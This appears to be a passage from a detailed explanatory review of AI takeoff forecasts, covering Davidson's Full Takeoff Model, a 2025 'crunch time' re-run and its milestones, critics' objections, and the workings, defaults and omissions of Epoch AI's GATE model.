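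The commenter accepted this as an explanation for the later median, but not for the 2%. They argued that there should be at least a 20% chance that nothing important delays AI, and 20% of 28% is almost 6%. They also thought robots might not be necessary, because AI could improve its own algorithms while companies turned chip factories over to AI and hired people for the physical work.

The author raised the estimate to 5%, and later to 18%. The author attributed most of the increase to the sliders on the forecasting site Metaculus rather than to a change of mind. The sliders had made it hard to draw a curve that stayed near zero until 2027 and then rose quickly.

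A second disagreement in the thread was partly about units. Another commenter thought the post put transformative AI five GPT-3-to-GPT-4-sized jumps away, when two seemed reasonable. The author replied that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was plausibly three orders of magnitude in effective compute rather than two orders of magnitude, so $10^{32}$ FLOP was only about 2.3 jumps away.

### The "crunch time" update

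The most thorough re-run is *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a LessWrong post from early 2025. "Crunch time" is the author's name for the period between wake-up and full automation. The author's two main changes to the model were to how fast AI was improving and how far it still had to go.

| Version | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original best guess | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
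| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The changes save about five and eight years separately but only about eleven together, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

The first change matches the model to Epoch AI's data on recent trends. Training compute for leading AI systems was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year. The original settings gave 2.5-fold. The author calls the new rate five times faster, but on the logarithmic scale that the model uses for automation, it is about 2.7 times faster.

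The playground has no single input for the growth of effective compute, so the author had to change several. A value of 1.5 in the table means growth of 150% a year, or a factor of 2.5.

| Input | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the share of chips used for training, before wake-up | 0.5475 | 1.5 |
| The same, after wake-up | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Growth in the share of resources going to hardware research | 0.01 | 0.14 |
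| Growth in the share of resources going to software research | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| AGI training requirement | $10^{36}$ | $2 \times 10^{32}$ |

For software, the author kept Davidson's returns of 1.25 and calculated that research input would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year to give threefold progress, since $2.4^{1.25} \approx 3$.

This growth rate was not measured, and other combinations of returns and input growth fit the same trend. With Kokotajlo's returns of 2.5, research input would need to grow by only about 55% a year. The choice matters little while people do the research. Once AI takes over the research, higher returns make progress accelerate much more sharply, so two users who agree about the past can get very different takeoffs.

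The second change replaces Cotra's brain comparison with an estimate of how much further the AI systems of late 2024 had to go. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose size is public, came to about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at the efficiency of 2022 algorithms. The author guessed the sizes of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their prices, and settled on about $10^{27}$ FLOP for the best systems.

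The author next guessed what share of AI research tasks these systems could automate, choosing 2.5% from a plausible range of 1% to 10%. On RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, the best AIs of late 2024 matched human researchers given about four hours, at around a tenth of the cost. With more time, people improved much more than the AIs did. Researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected AI to help mainly with software engineering at first, not with thinking of hypotheses. Neither source measures a share of tasks, and the author admits that the figure is hard to ground in data.

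Davidson's model puts about six orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do them all. At 2.5%, AI has covered about 0.7 of the six and has 5.3 left, which gives

$$10^{27} \times 10^{5.3} \approx 2 \times 10^{32} \text{ FLOP}$$

Growth of 12-fold a year would cover this distance in just under five years, by the end of 2029, even if AI did not speed up its own development. At that pace, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by only about eleven months, so it makes little difference whether the AI of 2024 could do 1% or 5% of the tasks. The size of the gap matters more, since two extra orders of magnitude would add nearly two years.

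The author left the gap unchanged, although Davidson and Kokotajlo thought a lower training requirement implied a narrower gap. The calculation also starts from a share of AI research tasks and ends with the whole economy, which the model treats as harder to automate.

### From the playground to spreadsheets

The author switched to spreadsheets for the detailed scenarios because the playground made it hard to read exact yearly values or make fine adjustments. The author also wanted growth to slow gradually as training became more expensive. If the trend continued past 2030, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and about as much again to serve customers.

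The spreadsheets leave out the model's main feature, the feedback loops through which useful AI makes the economy richer and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. The author added a speed-up by hand for roughly the last year before full automation, reasoning that AI contributes little to research before then. Apart from that year, the method is close to Cotra's, with a distance to cover and a speed that changes over time.

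The switch also reverses the effect of the FLOP gap. A narrower gap delays AGI in the playground but brings it closer in the spreadsheets. This is because the spreadsheets' author measures the gap from existing AI, so a narrower gap means a lower training requirement.

| | Conservative | Central | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks that 2024 AI could automate | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
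| Yearly growth in training computation | slows from 4-fold to 1.5-fold | slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold | no slowdown |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.5-fold | slows from 3-fold to about 2.25-fold | 3-fold |
| Full automation | 2035 or 2036 | 2027 or 2028 | end of 2026 |

The conservative scenario is so slow that the author compares it to an "AI winter". In it, data centres for the AI of 2035 cost only about $15 billion. Even in the central scenario, data centres cost about $10 billion in 2027, a figure the author later conceded was very likely too low.

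The description of takeoff still comes from the playground. In the updated run, people do most of the research until 2028, when AI can automate more than 80% of it. Effective compute then grows by about ten orders of magnitude in two years, after growing by five between 2022 and 2028. About six or seven of the ten come from algorithms and four from hardware.

The hardware figure is hard to believe because it means chips become about 10,000 times more cost-effective in two years, and building a chip factory alone takes at least that long. The author also suspected that the program retrains its largest AI continuously and instantly, while real companies take months to train and release a new one.

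### Checking the milestones

An outside reviewer of Davidson's report, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, criticised the lack of validation. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, or picking out surprising predictions that people could test by about 2027. The second kind of test is possible with the central scenario of the "crunch time" update, in which AI can automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028.

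The closest figure on record is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This looks like a good match for the 20% milestone and is not far from the 32% that Kokotajlo's settings gave for 2026.

However, the two measures differ. The update counts tasks that AI *could* readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Anthropic estimated how much work Claude led at one company under human supervision, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The 26% figure could be too high as an estimate of the update's measure if work that still needs a supervisor doesn't count as automated, or too low if people still lead work that AI could do.

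The February figure fits the scenario less well. If AI could already automate 10% of AI research at the end of 2025, Anthropic was using very little of that ability two months later. The rise to 26% in six months was also much steeper than the scenario's doubling over a year. A delay between what AI can do and what companies use it for might explain both differences, but the model doesn't include one.

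In the update, the author also predicted that in 2025 early agents would start to work, people in technology would commonly let AI draft their emails, and revenue at the leading companies would grow three- to tenfold. For 2026, the author expected most of society to start taking AGI seriously, investment to surge, and people to trust AI to write strong first drafts of academic research.

Evidence of the investment is easy to find. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported in late 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing about fourfold a year. The update assumed 2.5-fold growth in spending on training, though Anthropic's total also includes the cost of running its models for customers.

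The author also expected mass layoffs in certain industries in 2026, but thought a public backlash might slow them. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no general displacement of workers, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

The aggressive scenario has AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which is clearly wrong if people at Anthropic were still leading most of the research in August. But the author had also said to watch for papers in mathematics and computer science in which AI did most of the research, and that warning sign did appear. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and credited AI with the main ideas. AI had become very strong in some kinds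 of research well before it could do everything, as one would expect from a wide FLOP gap.

### Objections to the automation curve

One of the reviewer's most serious concerns was the evidence for the FLOP gap. Progress within one game, such as Go, is weak evidence of how far apart the easiest and hardest useful tasks are. It can make the gap look too wide, because it includes amateur play that nobody would pay for, or too narrow, because it ignores how much harder other kinds of work are.

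The reviewer also objected to averaging estimates that are lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, the gap is at least five, not the average of three and a half. By this reasoning, the gap is probably wider than Davidson's four orders of magnitude, and takeoff is probably slower.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found a different problem in the formula that calculates the requirements for shares of tasks other than 20% and 100%. The table below gives these requirements, where $T$ is the training requirement for AGI and $u$ is the seventh root of the FLOP gap. The last column shows what happens if a user makes the hardest tasks 1,000 times harder but leaves the 20% level unchanged.

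| Share of tasks | Formula | $T = 10^{36}$, gap $10^4$ | $T = 10^{39}$, gap $10^7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $T/u^{9.5}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{30}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 10% | $T/u^{8.5}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{31}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 20% | $T/u^{7}$ | $10^{32}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| 50% | $T/u^{4}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{33}$ | $10^{35}$ |
| 100% | $T$ | $10^{36}$ | $10^{39}$ |

Raising the difficulty of the hardest tasks also made the easiest ones about twelve times easier, an unintended effect that moved wake-up about two and a half years earlier. The critic rewrote the formula so that the early requirements depend only on the 20% level. With the new formula, making the hardest tasks harder no longer moved wake-up, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

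Davidson argued in defence that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too. That is plausible as a general tendency, but the playground doesn't let users change their assumptions about only the hardest tasks.

The same critic disputed Davidson's conclusion that, for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. The conclusion holds in the model if a user only widens the gap, but it may not hold in reality, because whatever makes takeoff slow might also make it harder for AI to replace people in research. When the critic widened the gap to $10^7$, lowered the substitution parameter for research from −0.5 to −1.25, and removed the option of letting AI think for longer instead of training it more, takeoff became slower and AGI came later.

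### Do hardware and software simply multiply?

The reviewer also questioned whether a better algorithm is worth the same factor at every scale, as the definition of effective compute assumes. Researchers had compared transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The two performed equally well at about $3.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, but transformers improved faster with scale. Above that point, matching a transformer takes an LSTM with

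$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_0} = \left(\frac{C_{\text{transformer}}}{C_0}\right)^{1.18}$$

where $C_0$ is the computation at which they are equal. Between $10^{24}$ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs at the time, and $10^{36}$, the transformer's advantage grows by a further factor of $(10^{12})^{0.18}$, or about 150. If three more such inventions arrived before AGI, the model could underestimate algorithmic progress several million times over. The calculation rests on one pair of designs and extrapolates their trends across twelve orders of magnitude, so the exact factor means little. But the direction is clear, and no slider in the playground can express it.

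### Davidson's replies on data, money and research

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five reasons to expect AGI later than Davidson did. Davidson answered four of them.

Kannegieter argued that the quality of training data could fall as AI-written text fills the internet and courts restrict the use of copyrighted work. Davidson partly agreed, but thought that AI-generated data might eventually be better than random internet text. Kannegieter also argued that models like those of 2020 lack common sense and can't reason abstractly, however large they become. Davidson replied that many of these weaknesses shrink with scale, but accepted that AI might need new algorithms, such as ones for memory, and that this could delay full automation significantly.

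Davidson agreed that the model's assumptions about economic growth were "aggressive and unrealistic", but did not think they mattered much for AI progress. He thought progress depended mostly on the share of the economy that people invest in AI, not on the economy's size. The growth assumptions would matter more if slow adoption made investors recognise AI's potential later.

The fourth argument was for the harsher parallelisation penalty, which delays full automation by about five years under the best guess. Kokotajlo tried the same change with his preferred settings and got a delay of only three years. Davidson argued that a harsh penalty could make the final acceleration after AGI larger, because if many researchers working side by side get in each other's way, running fewer AIs at much higher speed is a great advantage. Kokotajlo objected that an AI that doubles each researcher's speed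 does not add researchers, so the penalty should not apply to it.

Kannegieter's last argument concerned Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimated that a Chinese invasion would delay AI by 20 months, and quoted a 40% chance of invasion by 2035 from Metaculus. Together these give an average delay of about eight months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

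Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about profits. Davidson called the model's treatment of them a significant weakness, because AI companies might fail to capture the value they create and then be unable to pay for training runs much above, say, $5 billion, even after investors had recognized AI's economic potential. The reader also thought that semi-endogenous growth theory had little evidence. Davidson answered that it fits the data better than the alternatives, and that it agrees with a simple extrapolation of past progress unless research input grows faster than usual.

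### Scott Alexander's doubts

Scott Alexander discussed the report at length in 2023 and was mostly impressed, but he suspected that forecasts like this one follow the prevailing opinion of their time, because a modeller who gets a strange result may keep reconsidering the inputs until the answer looks sensible. Davidson's median of 2043 was close to what many people in the field already believed. Alexander trusted the three-year takeoff estimate more, because there was no popular opinion for it to match and it sounded "kind of crazy".

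Alexander also noticed that Cotra had by then moved her estimate to 2040, earlier than Davidson's, even though the feedback loops Davidson added should bring AGI closer. Davidson's wake-up date, around 2034, already looked much too late.

Alexander found that most changes in the playground moved the date of AGI without removing the explosion. Setting the parallelisation penalty near zero removed the explosion, and so did the conservative preset, even after Alexander restored the penalty to its usual value. Alexander could not work out which of the preset's other inputs was responsible. Davidson told Alexander that the curves flatten after the explosion partly because technology approaches physical limits and partly because the model leaves out robots that build more robots and chips.

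The deepest disagreement was with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect a sudden jump in ability, perhaps from a new kind of AI. Their favourite example is human evolution, because our brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, but only humans have been to the moon. A common answer is that evolution did not select for engineering ability. Davidson strengthened the researchers' argument by imagining that evolution had selected only for speed. In his example, it produces cheetahs and falcons, and then by accident produces humans, who are slow but invent cars and rockets.

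Davidson took this as modest evidence that some new technique could speed up AI progress enormously within months. It is a single, hypothetical example, and AI research does not work much like evolution. Davidson treated such a jump as a very narrow FLOP gap, but Alexander thought this missed the point, because a new kind of AI might need less computation than existing systems. Someone clever enough could then invent it at any time, regardless of how large training runs were.

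## How Epoch AI's GATE model works

Epoch AI's GATE calculates how much a society that could foresee the future would choose to invest in AI, whereas in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, spending on AI follows growth rates that the user sets in advance. Epoch AI describes GATE as an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, where it joins a climate model to an economic model. GATE uses a model of computing power in place of the climate model.

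The program has three modules. The compute module turns investment into effective compute. The automation module uses effective compute to determine what share of tasks AI can do and how many AI workers there are to do them. The production module combines these workers with people and machines to calculate gross world product (GWP), part of which becomes the next round of investment. Simulations start in 2025 and advance one year at a time.

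### Buying computing power

Society can increase its effective compute by installing more chips, by paying for research on chips, or by paying for research on algorithms.

The stock of physical computing power, $Q$, is measured in FLOP per year and follows

$$\dot Q = iH - \delta Q$$

Here $i$ is the value of the chips that society installs each year, excluding the extra cost of installing them quickly. Hardware efficiency, $H$, is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar of chips provides. The last term, $\delta$, is the share of the stock that fails each year. Its default of 30% comes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average.

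Chip factories take years to build, so a sudden rush for chips drives up their cost. In GATE, installing chips worth $i$ costs a total of

$$I = \frac{Q}{\chi a H}\left[\left(1 + \frac{a\,iH}{Q}\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

With the defaults of $a = 2$ years and $\chi = 4$, increasing the world's computing power by a quarter in one year costs about twice as much as making the same increase gradually. The multiple is 3.75 for an increase of half and 10 for a doubling. Even replacing the 30% of chips that fail each year costs 2.3 times as much as it would without the penalty for speed.

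Decent evidence supports the two-year figure, since the 635 chip factories in one survey took 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, depending on the region. There is much less evidence for the exponent. Economists usually use an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI assumed a higher one for AI chips because their supply chain is complicated.

### Paying for research

GATE models research on chips and algorithms with the same semi-endogenous law Davidson used, in which ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Its research input is money, not the number of researchers. The exponent on that input is $\lambda = 0.14$, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%.

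Epoch AI got this exponent by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35. The 0.4 comes from the history of the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good data on how much work went into each improvement. The 0.35 accounts for part of any budget increase going to higher prices, such as researchers' salaries, instead of more research.

The default returns to hardware research, 5.2, are Davidson's estimate. The software default, 1.25, comes from a 2024 study in which Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, and colleagues examined several kinds of software. The documentation treats the software figure as the returns to dollars spent. If it instead measures the returns to research work, and doubling the budget buys only 0.35 doublings of that work, the returns to spending would be about 0.44. In the long run, software efficiency would then grow less than half as fast as spending, rather than faster.

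GATE also limits how far either technology can improve. The program multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency, $S$, by

$$\Lambda = \frac{\log S_{\max} - \log S}{\log S_{\max} - \log S_0}$$

where $S_0$ is the efficiency in 2025 and $S_{\max}$ is the limit. This factor starts at 1 and falls to 0 as software approaches the limit, which by default is 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025. When algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2025, they are halfway there on a logarithmic scale, and progress is half as fast as it would be without the limit. Hardware has the same kind of limit at 100,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

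Epoch AI calls the software limit "highly speculative". One argument, based on a theoretical minimum size for an image classifier, suggests that algorithms in that field could still improve by ten orders of magnitude. Another, which compares Davidson's training requirement for AGI with the computation a human brain does in 30 years, suggests room for twelve. The default is only four, based on the assumption that the progress of the decade after 2014 is repeated once. At the threefold yearly improvement in the "crunch time" update, algorithms would reach that limit in about eight years, so the choice of limit affects the part of the simulation that users care about most.

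GATE also limits total computation, because chips produce heat. The default limit, $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP per year, is what the best possible chips of the current type could do with 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates. This is about ten orders of magnitude more than the computing power available for running AI at the start, so the limit is unlikely to matter before full automation.

Effective compute is the usable stock of physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. As in the Full Takeoff Model, better chip designs improve only new chips.

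### From compute to automated tasks

GATE's line of tasks covers physical work as well as cognitive work. The share that AI can do depends on $C$, the effective compute of the largest training run after an adjustment for how long the AI can think. If $T$ is the AGI training requirement and $\Delta$ is the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude, then within the gap

$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} T - \Delta)}{\Delta}$$

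The share stays at $f_0$ below the gap, rises in a straight line across it, and stays at 1 above it. By default $f_0$ is 10%. Epoch AI chose a figure above zero because running AI would otherwise be worth nothing at the start, and 10% roughly matches what the world already spends on computing.

Users set the gap as a percentage of the remaining distance to AGI. GATE's first training run is about the size of Google's Gemini Ultra, at $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and AGI requires $10^{36.5}$ FLOP by default, so the distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude. The default FLOP gap fraction of 55% makes the gap about 5.9 orders of magnitude, so automation starts to rise at about $10^{30.6}$ FLOP. AI can do 55% of tasks at about $10^{33.5}$ FLOP.

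A percentage has a practical advantage over Davidson's fixed number because the gap adjusts automatically. If a user lowers the training requirement to $10^{33}$, the gap shrinks to about four orders of magnitude. In the takeoffspeeds.com playground, users who made the same change had to decide separately whether to narrow the gap.

The evidence for both numbers is weak. The training requirement is a rough central estimate from Cotra's biological anchors. Cotra counted operations at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms, while GATE uses 2025 efficiency, and Epoch AI does not mention a conversion. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year between 2020 and 2025, converting would lower the requirement by a factor of more than 100.

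Epoch AI based the gap on predictions that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. Ten years of growth in training compute at the trend of the time would increase the largest run by about five orders of magnitude, to roughly $10^{30.5}$ FLOP, which is where the slope starts by default.

### Training a bigger AI or letting it think for longer

GATE divides effective compute between training AI and running it, which is called inference. Training uses compute only once, since anyone can copy the finished AI, while inference uses compute every time the AI runs. As in the Full Takeoff Model, more inference can partly replace training.

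By default, 100 times as much inference compute has the same effect as ten times as much training compute. Inference compute can be scaled up by at most a factor of 100,000, which is equivalent to scaling up training compute by $10^{2.5}$, or about 300. An AI trained with $10^{34}$ FLOP could therefore do every task with enough inference compute, so full automation is much closer than the headline requirement suggests. The share of tasks that are automated starts to rise once the largest training run reaches about $10^{28}$ FLOP, a little over 200 times its starting size.

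Thinking for longer makes AI workers expensive. The computation needed to match one human worker on task $i$ for a year is

$$R_i = \max\left(1, \frac{C_i}{C_T}\right)^{m} \times 10^{15 + 9i}$$

where $C_i$ is the training compute that the task calls for, $C_T$ is the largest training run so far, and $m = 2$. The second factor is the minimum cost. It runs from $10^{15}$ FLOP per year for the easiest task, which Epoch AI based on early software for reading printed characters, to $10^{24}$ for the hardest, somewhat above estimates for a human brain.

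For example, a task about three quarters of the way along the line calls for $10^{35}$ FLOP of training. Once a training run reaches that size, one AI worker needs about $10^{22}$ FLOP per year, a third of what an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can provide. If the largest training run has reached only $10^{34}$ FLOP, the same worker needs 100 times as much compute, or about 30 chips. Society might prefer to leave the task to people until a larger training run makes the AI cheaper.

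GATE treats all training as a single run that never ends. Real companies train many separate systems, but Epoch AI argues that this makes little difference, because training compute grows so fast that the latest additions account for most of the total.

### A worked example of production

GATE adds human and AI workers together on each task that AI can do, and counts only people on the rest. It then combines all tasks with a CES function to get *effective labour*, $E$:

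$$E = \left(\int_0^1 (L_i + N_i)^{\rho}\, di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$L_i$ and $N_i$ are the numbers of human and AI workers on task $i$. Effective labour is roughly the number of people needed to do the same work without AI. The default substitution parameter is $\rho = -0.65$, so tasks that only people can do limit the total.

Suppose that AI takes over a share $f$ of tasks and that AI labour on them is unlimited. Because $\rho$ is negative, tasks with unlimited labour add nothing to the integral, and only the other tasks count. If everyone moves to those, each has $L/(1-f)$ workers, where $L$ is the original number per task. This gives

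$$\frac{E}{L} = \left[(1-f)\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = (1-f)^{1/\rho - 1}$$

With $f = 0.3$ the exponent is −2.54, and effective labour rises to about 2.5 times its old level. Davidson worked out the same ceiling for AI and human labour alone, with a slightly lower $\rho$.

Workers also need buildings and machines. GATE combines effective labour with capital, $K$, in a Cobb-Douglas function:

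$$Y = A\,E^{0.65} K^{0.35}$$

$Y$ is GWP, and $A$ is total factor productivity, the general level of technology. If capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of $2.5^{0.65}$, or about 1.8. Once capital has also grown to 2.5 times its old level, output reaches 2.5 times its old level.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column shows the result if nobody changes tasks, including the people whose work AI takes over.

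| Tasks with unlimited AI labour | Effective labour | Output, same capital | Output, same capital, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 350 times | 45 times | 10 times |

All these figures compare the economy with one that has no automation. GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated, so raising that share to 30% would increase output by only about half.

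Epoch AI based $\rho$ on two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, 0.45 and 0.87, from a survey by Knoblach and colleagues. It converted each into a value of $\rho$ and averaged them, which gives −0.69, close to the value GATE uses. But the estimates measure how easily capital can replace labour in the US economy, while $\rho$ in GATE represents how easily one kind of work can replace another. These could be very different, and a small change in $\rho$ has a large effect when most tasks are automated.

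The function can also include an input in fixed supply, such as land. That input's weight is zero by default, so it doesn't limit growth.

### The planner

In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker called a social planner runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Every year the planner divides output between consumption and investment in ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides effective compute between training and inference.

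The aim is to maximise the household's lifetime utility,

$$\int_0^{\infty} e^{-(\beta - g)t}\, \frac{c(t)^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta}\, dt$$

where $c$ is consumption per person. The discount rate $\beta$, 5% by default, makes the future count for less, and population growth $g$, 0.25%, offsets this slightly because more people will be alive to benefit.

The parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth about a twenty-eighth as much to someone ten times richer. Investing in AI reduces consumption for households today and raises it for much richer households later, so a higher $\eta$ makes the planner less willing to invest.

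By default, the planner knows every equation and future value in the simulation, including that AI will eventually do all tasks, so large investments can make sense long before AI earns anything. In the launch post, *GATE*, Epoch AI calls it unrealistic that the default planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI.

According to Epoch AI's documentation, the first years of a run look so different from the present because GATE calculates the best investments from the start instead of reproducing what people actually invest. These years are therefore better read as advice to a world government than as a forecast of what companies will do.

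### Why the program has to search

The Full Takeoff Model can calculate one year at a time because its rules set how much people invest. In GATE, the best investment for 2026 depends on what AI will be worth in 2040, which in turn depends on the investment in 2026, so the years can't be calculated one at a time. The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so the program searches for a good investment plan.

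Each year involves five independent choices. The playground typically covers 80 years, but the program computes a plan for 160, because a planner who expected the world to end after 80 years would stop investing towards the end. A plan therefore has 800 numbers.

The program starts with a guess at all 800 numbers and simulates the economy to find the lifetime utility. It then works out which small changes to the numbers would raise utility the most, makes them and simulates the economy again, repeating this until the improvements become negligible. This method, gradient descent, is also the basis for training neural networks. The program can directly calculate the best way to spread workers over tasks, so it doesn't have to search for that.

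Each time a user changes an input, the program starts a new search, which takes far more computation than a single pass through the years. The curves can also look jagged, because the program moves in steps of a year and sorts AI workers into only 20 groups of tasks. The greater risk is that the search stops at a plan that is better than all similar plans but worse than some very different one, so a strange bend in a graph may come from a failed search rather than from the economics.

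Epoch AI warns users about such optimisation errors and suggests testing for them by changing the settings slightly. If the result changes a lot, it is probably an error. The program also runs its own checks. In one, it solves a simplified version of the problem with far fewer choices. If the simplified plan leaves households better off than the full one, the full search has failed.

The calculation becomes unstable if $\rho$ is far below zero. Extreme values of $\eta$ can make the slope that guides the search too steep or too flat. A very small FLOP gap makes automation jump from one year to the next.

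Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says the model has more than 40 parameters, calls the solver a "clunky variant of gradient descent" and describes the add-ons as a further source of instability. Its author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to rebuild the playground from the published equations. The copy worked as a website, but its economic growth figures were far lower than the original's. The author suspected that the numerical search would be the hardest part for an AI to get right. Anyone checking GATE independently faces the same difficulty, because using the same equations doesn't guarantee the same curves.

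### Defaults and ranges

Users can change most inputs by hand or load a ready-made set of low, median or high values. They can also save a run and compare it with another. The table shows the most important inputs, with the ranges that Epoch AI considers plausible.

| Input | Default | Range | Where the default comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | $10^{36.5}$ FLOP | $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ | Cotra's biological anchors |
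| FLOP gap fraction | 55% | 40% to 80% | Predictions of automation within a decade |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 | Studies of several kinds of software |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 | Davidson's data on graphics processors |
| Software limit, relative to 2025 | 10,000 times | 100 to $10^{12}$ times | One more decade of recent progress |
| Hardware limit, relative to 2025 | 100,000 times | 1,000 to $10^{7}$ times | Energy use of the best possible chips |
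| Steepness of chip costs, $\chi$ | 4 | 3 to 5 | Judgement |
| Most extra inference that helps | $10^{5}$ times | $10^{3}$ to $10^{7}$ times | Research on ways to replace training |
| Substitution parameter, $\rho$ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Studies of capital and labour |
| Weight of capital | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Capital's usual share of income |
| Discount rate | 5% | 3% to 7% | Rates used in public policy |

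In Epoch AI's experience, four inputs to GATE matter most: the training requirement, the FLOP gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research. The first two determine how much effective compute automation takes, and the other two determine how expensive that compute is. Davidson's ranking for the Full Takeoff Model also put the training requirement and the gap at the top. Epoch AI's ranking for GATE is only an impression from using the model, and the documentation still describes a proper sensitivity analysis as future work.

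The program reports gross world product, consumption, each kind of investment, the largest training run, the share of tasks that are automated, and the efficiency of chips and algorithms. It does not report wages, prices or interest rates, because in the model a planner decides everything and there are no markets. This makes GATE harder to test, since investors' expectations of AI would show up in interest rates and share prices years before they showed up in output.

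### The three add-ons

By default, the planner has perfect foresight, counts every benefit of research and can move workers freely. Three optional add-ons make these assumptions less generous. Potlogea and Ho explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that the team built the add-ons because growth in the default runs looked implausibly fast. The team left them switched off because adding obstacles until the results looked reasonable would force the model to give a particular answer.

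The *R&D wedge* accounts for the fact that a company doesn't receive all the benefits of the research it pays for, because competitors copy its ideas. With this add-on, GATE divides research spending by 8 by default before calculating how much progress the spending produces. Progress at a given budget slows by only about a quarter, because research responds so weakly to money in GATE. Epoch AI concedes that the add-on also reduces the benefit of research to society, although copying only reduces what the company earns from it.

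The second add-on makes the planner uncertain about how much work AI will ever be able to do. The user lists several possible maximum shares and gives each a probability. In Epoch AI's example, investors start with a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance of full automation. When AI passes the halfway mark, the first possibility is ruled out. The documentation divides its 50% equally between the other two, which gives 55% for a limit of 80% and 45% for full automation. (The usual rule of probability would keep the ratio between them and give 60% and 40%.)

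The highest share on the list is always the true one, whatever investors believe. The add-on can therefore show how mistaken doubts slow investment, but not what happens if investors expect full automation and are wrong. A user who believes that some tasks will always need people can put all the probability on a lower maximum, such as 80%. In the calculation above, effective labour could then rise at most about 60-fold for a given number of people.

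The third add-on stops people from moving to other tasks when AI takes over their own. An accountant whose work AI can do remains an accountant, and the tasks that still need people get no extra workers. In the table of worked examples, when AI has taken over 90% of tasks, output with the same capital rises tenfold with this add-on instead of 45-fold. In reality, some people retrain and others don't, but GATE has no setting between the two extremes.

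### What GATE leaves out

Total factor productivity never changes in GATE. AI can add workers, but neither AI nor people can invent a better battery or a new medicine. *GATE* acknowledges that including progress outside AI would make growth even faster. The model omits this progress partly because, if AI also sped up general research, future consumption could become infinite in the equations, and the planner couldn't tell which of two infinitely good plans was better.

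GATE also leaves out the research that AI itself could do on AI. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI takes over research tasks one by one. Research in GATE depends only on money, so AI speeds it up mainly by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho point out that this practically rules out a software intelligence explosion. For software efficiency to improve by several orders of magnitude in a year, the whole economy would have to grow at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

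Other omissions make automation look too easy. AI workers in GATE need no bodies, so construction work differs from office work only in how much computation its tasks take. *GATE* acknowledges that many jobs would require robots, but its equations leave out the cost and time of building them. The model also omits shortages of training data and laws that reserve certain jobs, such as that of a judge, for people.

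Very large training runs might also be physically impractical. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ FLOP. By default, full automation in GATE takes at least $10^{34}$ effective FLOP of training. Even with algorithms at their limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency, that means at least $10^{30}$ physical FLOP, which is well within that range.

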